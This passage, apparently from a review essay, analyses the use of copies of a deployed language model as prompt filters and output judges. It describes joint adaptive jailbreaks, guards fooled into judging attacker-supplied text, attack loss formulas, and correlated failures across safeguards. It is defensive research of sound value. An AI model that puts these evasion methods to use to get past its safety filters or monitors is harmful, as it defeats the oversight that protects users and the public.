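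The Vicuna results contradict the strong version of the argument. On 59 of 100 requests, Vicuna interpreted a prompt well enough to answer it without refusing, yet still labelled it safe. The results fit a weaker version better, because suffixes tuned jointly to jailbreak the deployed model and get past the evaluator were worse at jailbreaking. The reduction was moderate when Vicuna was the evaluator and large when Llama 2 was.

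The argument wrongly treats understanding as a single ability that works the same way in both roles. Ding and colleagues found that models rely on different words when they judge a prompt and when they follow it. This difference helps the defender when an attacker disguises a request without considering the judge, but an attacker who knows about the judge can exploit it. A clearly worded prompt might also get past the judge by persuading it, confusing it about its task or making a harmful purpose look legitimate.

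*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) raises a theoretical objection by proving that some language models have no efficient prompt filter. An attacker can easily construct harmful prompts for these models that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. A model can therefore interpret a prompt that its filter cannot, though the proof does not establish that today's chatbots are among these models. Such a gap also seems more plausible for a small filter than for a full copy, because a filter with enough compute to run the whole model can check what the prompt does. That filter must still judge the output, and the paper identifies a setting in which this is also computationally intractable.

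Armstrong and colleagues propose adding more safeguards that an attack would have to get past. An evaluator could also check the answer, and another model could rewrite the prompt before any model answers it. In their tests, an evaluator that read the answers caught all three jailbreak prompts that had passed a prompt evaluator, but three is a very small sample, and nobody had designed the prompts to beat either check.

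### Different vocabularies

Cai and colleagues, whose filter runs trials on small draft models, offer another reason why joint attacks might be hard. They write the attacker's objective as a loss to minimise:

L(x) = −log p_M(y | x) + λ log p_D(y | x)

Here y is a harmful answer, p_M and p_D are the probabilities that the deployed model and the draft model assign to it, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evading the draft model. The first term rewards prompts that make the deployed model likely to write y, and the second penalises prompts that make the draft model likely to write it too.

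A gradient search changes the prompt token by token, but the two models divide text into different tokens, so the attacker must either restrict the search to tokens that both models share or find a way to translate between the two sets of tokens. Cai and colleagues conclude that this makes joint attacks difficult.

They did not run such an attack. They support the idea by noting that their filter worked well even though the draft and deployed models had different vocabularies, but the attacks in those experiments did not target the filter. The results from Brown and colleagues don't test the idea either, because their version of Vicuna is a further-trained Llama 2 and uses the same vocabulary.

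Different vocabularies probably slow down gradient searches, but they do not obstruct an attacker who works with ordinary text, for example by having a language model rewrite a prompt after each failure. Some attacks may not need to adapt. AutoDAN's prompts often failed to produce unsafe drafts even though nobody had tuned them against the draft model.

An identical copy has the same vocabulary as the deployed model, so it lacks this protection. In a verdict filter, the attacker can compute both losses with the same weights and tokens. In a trial run, however, using an identical copy creates a different obstacle. If the draft model is the deployed model and has the same context, p_D equals p_M and the loss becomes

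L(x) = −(1 − λ) log p_M(y | x)

For λ below 1, the joint search is an ordinary jailbreak search, and the trial should catch the prompts it finds. At λ = 1, the loss is zero for every prompt, so there is nothing to optimise. Above 1, the search moves away from the harmful answer. The attacker has to go back to exploiting random sampling, missing context or the judge. An exact copy used for the trial run is therefore better protected against the joint search than a small model with another vocabulary, though running the copy takes much more compute.

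### Stronger attacks on other defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one and had plenty of computing power. The researchers used gradients, reinforcement learning and automated search, and ran a competition with more than 500 people. The original reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

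| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | 3 | Over 95% |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter models | 4 | Over 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Tests that rely on a secret | 2 | 76% to 95% for one; over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task for the other |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers did not test them all on the same benchmarks or with the same attacks. Some of the defences target jailbreaks and others target prompt injection.

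None of the 12 tested defenses asks a copy of the deployed model to judge the prompt. The publicly documented filters in the test are small fine-tuned classifiers, and a large chat model may judge better. The automated search also received each filter's confidence score, which an operator can hide. Hiding it would not be enough, since people in the competition produced 123 successful injections under the strictest filter setting. Many of the texts that worked did not look harmful, so the filters could not have caught them without blocking many more legitimate inputs. This may be less of a problem with jailbreaks, because the request itself is harmful, whereas the goal of an injection may be as ordinary as deleting a file.

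The defences that rely on a secret are the most similar to a checking copy. They include known-answer detection and a method that runs the same model twice on the same data with different tasks. An attack on the second method succeeds if the model obeys the injected instructions in the real run but not in the test run. Automated search found such inputs 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time with information about how it worked. With that information, the search found text that affected the model differently depending on its task. This is evidence that attackers can exploit a difference in context between a trial and the real run.

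Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the resources their attacks required, which matter to an operator who can limit attempts or suspend accounts. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* tested a much weaker attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model that ran on a consumer graphics card and had ten attempts per request. The defence added safety instructions to each prompt and had the deployed model review its own answer in a fresh context. On Qwen2.5-7B, 9.7% of a fixed set of 300 harmful prompts succeeded. The attacker succeeded on 45.0% of the same harmful goals, compared with 74.3% without the defence.

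Most of the increase came from repeated attempts, not from learning how the defence responded. With the defence in place, an attacker that never saw the replies still achieved 41 of a sample of 100 goals. A limit on attempts would therefore have helped. The defence also raised the share of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that Qwen refused from 9.6% to 19.6%.

This system originally had an input filter, a classifier that selected which prompts got the extra protection. The researchers removed it because it classified 116 of the 300 harmful prompts as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. When other defences run only on the inputs that a filter flags, they never run on the harmful prompts it misses.

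Adding layers makes an attack harder, but *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that defeated a layered system in stages. It succeeded 71% of the time on a set of very harmful requests, where an earlier attack had never succeeded.

Some designers report better results against adaptive attackers. *SelfGrader* (2026) describes a prompt filter whose performance on Llama-3-8B-Instruct stayed stable against three attacks that adjust to feedback. The paper also tests the filter against a random search for text that makes it answer "allow". Wang and colleagues say the dedicated checking models they trained for SelfDefend are robust to adaptive jailbreaks, but SelfDefend did badly against X-Teaming in the later survey that some of them co-wrote. Outside tests also tend to be harsher than designers' own, as with Derya and Sunar's attack on JBShield.

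The latest Constitutional Classifiers system held up well under determined attack in Anthropic's reward programme, but it uses a trained guard and a probe, and reads the answer as well as the prompt. Nobody appears to have tested a prompted copy of a current large model as thoroughly.

### Training a guard to judge the right text

An attacker can fool a verdict filter even if it can recognise harm. Readers of Gorman and Armstrong's 2022 proposal found that a prompt can imitate the layout of the filter's instructions. The filter may then assess a harmless passage that the attacker supplies instead of the harmful request.

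*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) measured the problem in five guard models. For each guard, at least one type of imitation made it pass 93% or more of the harmful requests that it normally flagged. The main test used Shieldstral, a 3-billion-parameter guard that Mistral released in 2026. Its verdict depended on the passage that the attacker supplied. In a test with 39 requests, the attack always worked when that passage was harmless and never worked when it was clearly harmful. Simply telling the guard to disregard the request had no effect, so persuasion does not explain the failure.

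The guard passes the harmful request even though it remains in the input, unchanged and readable. This is another problem for the argument that clear prompts are easy to judge.

Several obvious fixes failed on Shieldstral. Adding a warning about instructions in the user's text made no difference. Keeping the guard's exact question secret didn't help either, because an attacker who guessed at it did just as well. Gorman and Armstrong had suggested marking the start and end of the user's text with a random sequence, but the attack still worked 93% of the time against markers of this kind. DATDP keeps its instructions in the system prompt, separate from the user's text, but one of the five guards does this too and still failed. The test did not include DATDP itself.

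Training worked much better. Kanwat trained Shieldstral to score any text at least as high as its most harmful part. Let f₀ be the score that the original guard gives a text when it reads that text alone. For an input c made up of segments s, the target score is

target(c) = max( f₀(c), max f₀(s) )

where the inner maximum covers all the segments. Suppose the original guard gives a harmful request 0.99 and the attacker's harmless passage 0.02, but is fooled into giving the combined text 0.03. The target for the combined text is 0.99. Scoring the whole text as well as its parts preserves the guard's ability to recognise harm that appears only when the parts are combined.

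The training set had 16,250 examples. It contained 5,000 prompts, each once in its original form and twice in altered versions, most of them attacks. The other 1,250 were harmless texts with form-like layouts, such as questionnaires and chat logs, so that the guard would not learn to flag structure alone. Training took about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

| Measure | Original guard | Trained guard |
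|---|---|---|
| Attack types left out of training that passed | 75.0% | 0.8% to 1.6% |
| Ordinary harmful prompts caught | 47.1% | 46.4% to 46.7% |
| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 5.9% | 5.2% to 5.3% |
| Requests passed under an adaptive search | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |

For comparison, Kanwat trained a guard to give an attacked input the score of the original prompt alone. This guard also stopped nearly all the standard attacks, but it learned to ignore whatever came after the original prompt. When the attacker put the harmful text there, it caught only 0.8% of the attacks. The guard trained to give the score of the most harmful part caught all of them.

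Training did not make Shieldstral more accurate on ordinary prompts, because its training targets came from the original guard. Shieldstral still missed more than half of the harmful prompts in the clean test. The method caused more false alarms on another guard, Llama Guard 3 1B. It cut the success rate of attack types left out of training from 82.0% to 2.5%, but raised the rate at which the guard flagged harmless text containing an imitation from 2.4% to 22.5%.

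The training helped little against an attacker who adapted to it (last row of the table). This attacker could see the guard's score and query the guard up to 300 times per request. Most of the successful inputs put the imitation in a position that the training examples had rarely covered, so broader training might stop some of them. But for 26 of the 47 requests, the attacker also succeeded with ordinary harmless text and no imitation. The text around a harmful request could therefore still affect the guard's score, even when nothing obscured which text the guard was supposed to judge.

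Special boundary tokens, which a user's text cannot produce, had almost no effect without training. Combined with training, they reduced the adaptive attacker's successes from 47 to 34 out of 50. That comparison used only one training run for each version.

An operator could train a checking copy in the same way. Kanwat used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so the operator could load the added weights only when the model acts as a judge. The two models would no longer be identical, but a verdict filter doesn't require that. In a trial run, the copy has no judging instructions for an attacker to imitate, so only the judge that reads its answers would need the training.

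Kanwat measured only whether the guards let the requests through, not whether a chatbot then answered them. The requests were in plain words, so a safety-trained model would probably refuse many of them. The attacker would still have to jailbreak the deployed model with the same input.

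## When the filter and the model fail on the same inputs

If the copy that checks prompts and the deployed model share a weakness, a jailbreak written for only one of them may also work on the other. The filter then adds much less protection than you would expect from its detection rate.

### The cost of correlated failures

The product a(x) × s(x) gives the chance of getting past both copies for a single input. Over many inputs, multiplying the average rates gives the wrong answer if the inputs that the filter tends to allow are also the ones that tend to work. Let a be the share of attack inputs that the filter allows, and b the share that would get a harmful answer from the deployed model. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two safeguards that see the same input:

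P(both fail) = ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

Here ρ is the correlation between the filter failing and the model failing. It is zero if the filter allows attacks that work on the model as often as attacks that don't, and positive if it allows the working attacks more often.

Suppose the filter allows 10% of attack inputs, and 5% of attack inputs would work on the deployed model. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of attacks get past both. If the failures have a correlation of 0.5, that rate rises by 0.5 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.3 percentage points, to about 3.8%, which is more than seven times as high.

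| Correlation (ρ) | Attacks that get past both | Working attacks that the filter stops |
|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 1.8% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% |

The filter blocks 90% of attack inputs in every row, but in the last row it blocks only attacks that the deployed model would have resisted anyway. The correlation can reach 1 only if a and b are equal. In this example it cannot go above 0.69, because only 5% of the attacks work.

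### How correlated are two copies?

Published results for some identical copies are detailed enough to calculate ρ. The first three rows below use Ding and colleagues' 500 prompts. The last two use SelfDefend results averaged over ten kinds of attack, using the question that worked better for each model.

| Model in both roles | Filter allows, all attacks | Filter allows, working attacks | Correlation (ρ) |
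|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 44% | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8% | 12% | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 15% | −0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 36% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 16% | 0.23 |

If the failures were independent, the two middle columns would match. For GPT-4, the filter allowed attacks that worked on the model more than twice as often as attacks in general, so 5.0% of attacks got past both, rather than the 2.2% that multiplying the two failure rates would predict. The figure for Qwen is so close to zero that rounding and chance could account for much of it.

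These correlations are far from 1, so a copy does not simply repeat the deployed model's mistakes. But when the two failure rates are very different, ρ can be low even if the failures overlap heavily. The attacks worked on Llama-3.1-70B 65% of the time and its copy missed only 8% of them, so ρ could not have been much above 0.2 even if every missed attack had worked. Nearly every one did. The third column is a better guide for an operator because it shows how often a working attack gets through.

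All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody had designed the attacks to get past the filter. When attackers target both copies, a much larger share of the prompts that jailbreak the model also get past the filter. In the joint attacks on Vicuna, the filter stopped as few as two of the 61 prompts that jailbroke the model.

### What "500 times harder" assumes

Armstrong and colleagues estimate that DATDP makes Best-of-N jailbreaking about 500 times harder. This matches their test on prompts that had already jailbroken Llama-3-8B, in which the same model, used as the evaluator, allowed one in 500. The estimate does not depend on multiplying two separate failure rates.

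The estimate does depend on the filter being equally effective everywhere. Best-of-N's success rate rises with the number of attempts in a regular pattern, a power law. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the filter has a "constant, roughly 99.7% effectiveness" and so increases the number of attempts by a fixed factor without changing the pattern. (Exactly 99.7% would give a factor of 333, and the 99.8% measured on working attacks gives 500.)

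Across all the harmful test sets, the two evaluators, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-8B, wrongly allowed a prompt 12 times, and these cases came from only seven of the 159 underlying requests. Five of these cases were requests for a persuasive article on a political or historical subject, and four were versions of a short request for racist abuse.

The factor could vary widely between requests. The random test set had ten scrambled versions of each request, and one of the ten for that short request got past both evaluators. If working versions pass at the same rate, the filter makes this request about ten times harder to jailbreak, not 500. Ten prompts are too few for a good estimate, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about two times to 400. Still, an attacker who wants something from one of the weak categories faces a much weaker filter than average, while one who wants weapon instructions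 may face a stronger one.

Each evaluator missed only one of the 1,590 prompts in that set, and it was the same prompt. If each had missed one prompt at random, the chance of both missing the same one would have been one in 1,590. This is only one case, but it suggests that models from different companies can share a blind spot.

The factor probably varies even more between types of attack. In Yin and colleagues' tests, SelfDefend's intent question cut the success rate of random-search prompts by a factor of about 21, but cut the success rate of role-play prompts by a factor of only 1.1. A factor measured on scrambled text is therefore weak evidence of how well DATDP would protect against role-play, and an attacker can try both types and use the one that works.

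### Why copies fail together

An identical copy of the model had the same training, so it has the same gaps. If safety training covered a language poorly, the copy may be bad at both recognising harm and refusing in that language. The copy of GPT-4 used as a filter missed more of the harmful Bengali questions than GPT-4 answered unsafely. Encoded requests and requests written as computer code can cause the same problem.

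The effect of a shared knowledge gap depends on what the model is missing. If it can't interpret a slang word for a drug, the copy may allow a question that uses the word, but the deployed model probably can't give a useful answer either. The gap is dangerous when the model can answer but doesn't identify the danger. For example, it might explain each step of a process correctly without identifying what the steps produce together.

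The copy, like the model it protects, is trained to follow instructions, and the text it judges may contain some. OpenAI's developer guide *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023) warns that language models used as guardrails "have the same vulnerabilities as your base LLM call itself", and that a prompt injection could evade both the guardrail and the model. *Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025), a report from the security vendor HiddenLayer, describes an input that got past both a model and its language-model judge in OpenAI's Guardrails framework.

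Some overlap comes from the requests rather than from any flaw in the models. A mild or ambiguous request is more likely both to get a "safe" verdict and to be answered. To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Vicuna-7B, a 2023 model, behind each of seven safeguards separately and checked whether the same harmful requests succeeded each time. The average correlation between pairs of safeguards was 0.585, excluding pairs with the guard classifier, which blocked nearly everything. It fell to 0.171 after adjusting for how often each request succeeded with no safeguard.

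They also ran the same attack twice with no safeguard, and the results of the two runs had a correlation of 0.62. Two safeguards can therefore seem to share a weakness just because both were tested on the same easy requests. On a more cautious model, Llama-2-7B, the difficulty of the requests accounted for only about a third of the correlation. An operator who sees a high correlation should check which requests produce it before replacing the filter. If most of them ask for opinionated essays, both copies may just treat such essays as acceptable.

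### What separates the copies

The copies differ mainly in their task, and Ding and colleagues found that this changes which words they rely on. This is probably why the correlations in the table above are so low for models with identical weights.

The filter and the model can also fail on different inputs if they see different context. OpenAI reports that some customers' guardrails read only the latest message, so that a long conversation cannot confuse the filter. This removes one cause of shared failure but keeps the filter from seeing attacks that build up over several messages.

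Random sampling helps least. It may let one copy resist an input that jailbreaks the other, but an attacker can resend the input, and asking the filter several times doesn't remove any blind spot the copies share.

### Different models make many of the same mistakes

Using another company's model as the checker helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the model being protected. Several studies have found that language models' mistakes are surprisingly similar.

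*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Sharing an architecture added 8 points on the second. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across different companies and architectures.

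Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. Two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement also takes into account the probability each model gives to each option. When the researchers compared only models of similar ability from different developers, κ rose with accuracy. They don't claim to know why, and harder questions accounted for little of the trend.

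Neither result gives a value of ρ for a filter. A filter chooses between "safe" and "unsafe", so two filters that are both wrong about a prompt always give the same wrong answer. The relevant quantity is how often both are wrong about the same prompt, which Kim and colleagues' main measure leaves out. The questions also tested knowledge and reasoning, not the recognition of harm. Still, the studies give reason to doubt that using a model from a different company guarantees independent mistakes, especially if both models are among the best available.

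Goel and colleagues' second experiment is closer to an output check or to the judge in a trial run. Nine models marked other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions. If the same bias affects judgements of harm, a copy may be too lenient towards its own model's answers. The bias may not carry over, however, because a judge has to know the right answer to recognise a wrong one, but may not need to know it to recognise a dangerous one.

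Two later studies did measure the correlation between errors directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, and compared their labels with the majority of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation ρ̄ among k judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

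n = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ̄]

Nine judges whose errors have an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open models, which together were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Model family had a clear effect on one dataset, but the ten judges were still worth only about 3.4 independent ones there.

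Kohli's different models had a higher correlation than any calculated above for identical copies. The comparison is rough, since many of Kohli's items were ambiguous and the judges had similar error rates, which allows a higher correlation. But all nine models did the same task, whereas a checking copy and a deployed model do different ones. Giving a copy of the deployed model a different task may reduce the correlation between their errors at least as much as giving a different model the same task.

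### Jailbreaks that work on several models

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied harmful inputs instead of exam questions. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests and collected ten answers to each of the 10,329 prompts from 20 open models of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 harmless prompts. For each of these, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model and calculated how much the two lists overlapped.

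The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair shared only a few jailbreaks, though some dissimilar pairs also shared many. The pattern was clearer among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

The researchers then made models more alike by training one on another's answers to harmless requests. Training Qwen-2.5 14B on answers from Gemma-2 27B increased the overlap from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that worked on the trained Qwen model became more effective on Gemma. An operator who trains a small checker on the deployed model's ordinary answers could therefore accidentally give the checker some of the same weaknesses.

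All 20 models were answering the prompts, so the study does not show whether a jailbreak would also change a model's verdict. It applies more directly to trial runs, where shared weaknesses are useful, unlike in a verdict filter. A trial run misses an attack when the trial model resists it but the deployed model does not. Cai and colleagues' use of draft models depends on jailbreaks transferring from large models to small ones.

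### Is a different checker better?

A different checker can be less accurate than a copy and still give as much protection, but only if its failures are less correlated with the deployed model's. Suppose 5% of attacks work on the deployed model. If a copy also misses 5% of attacks, and its failures have a correlation of 0.2 with the model's, 1.2% of attacks would get past both. With a different checker that misses 10%, only 0.5% would get past both if its failures were independent of the model's. If the correlation were 0.1, the figure would be about 1.2%, the same as with the copy.

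There is limited evidence that using a filter from another model family helps. In Brown and colleagues' joint attacks, Llama 2 was a better checker for Vicuna than a second Vicuna was, but Llama 2 was also the more cautious model. Claude was hardly better than Llama-3-8B at catching prompts that had jailbroken Llama-3-8B.

A checker trained for the task has stronger support. Angell and colleagues favour external classifiers, partly because developers can update them without changing the deployed model. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on Vicuna, an 8-billion-parameter guard classifier cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, even though the attack searched specifically for prompts that the guard would allow. But a second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget. The guard's effectiveness depended heavily on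 the type of attack, as DATDP's probably does.

Safeguards that use different signals, such as a perplexity filter and an activation probe, can still fail on the same inputs. In the same tests, the perplexity filter and two probes set to block 1% of ordinary instructions failed together because they caught almost none of the readable attack prompts. Combining six safeguards without the guard reduced the attack's success rate to 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. A prediction based on which requests had succeeded against all six separately would have been 47%.

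The combination also blocked far more harmless prompts. Of 100 harmless prompts chosen to resemble harmful ones, Vicuna refused 8 on its own and 83 with all seven safeguards. With the same safeguards, it refused 398 of a second set of 400 such prompts. Much of the increase came from two safeguards that changed the model's instructions or its input, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. Anthropic's probe and guard made a more successful pair, but each was already good at detecting attacks on its own. OpenAI also recommends combining a language model with fixed rules or conventional classifiers, and warns against making guardrails so strict that they refuse innocent requests.

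Output checks use different evidence from input filters, since a disguise in the prompt may not appear in the answer. If the judge that checks the answer is a copy of the model, it still shares the model's weaknesses. A judge from a different model family that reads both the prompt and the answer would share fewer of them, but it can run only after the model has generated the answer.

The best argument for an identical copy is that it can understand whatever the deployed model understands. A smaller checker may be unable to read an encoded request that the deployed model can read, so it passes the request as meaningless text and the deployed model answers it. This may be why Llama Guard missed most of the encoded requests in Yang and colleagues' tests. The gap grows as the deployed model becomes more capable, so a small guard that is adequate today may fall behind after an upgrade. A copy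 improves with the deployed model, but it can still miss the harm in a request it understands, as GPT-4's results in Bengali show.

Xu and colleagues' survey distinguishes attacks that exploit a particular model's flaws, such as poor handling of a language, from attacks that use persuasion or role-play to exploit language models' tendency to be helpful and follow instructions. A different model may not have the flaw that the first kind exploits. Switching to another general-purpose chatbot is less likely to help with the second kind, and training the checker to judge text instead of obeying it is more promising. An operator can also train a copy this way, and it should keep most of its understanding.

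An operator can compare these options by collecting attacks that already work on the deployed model, covering several types of disguise, and measuring how many each checker allows. This does not require estimating ρ.
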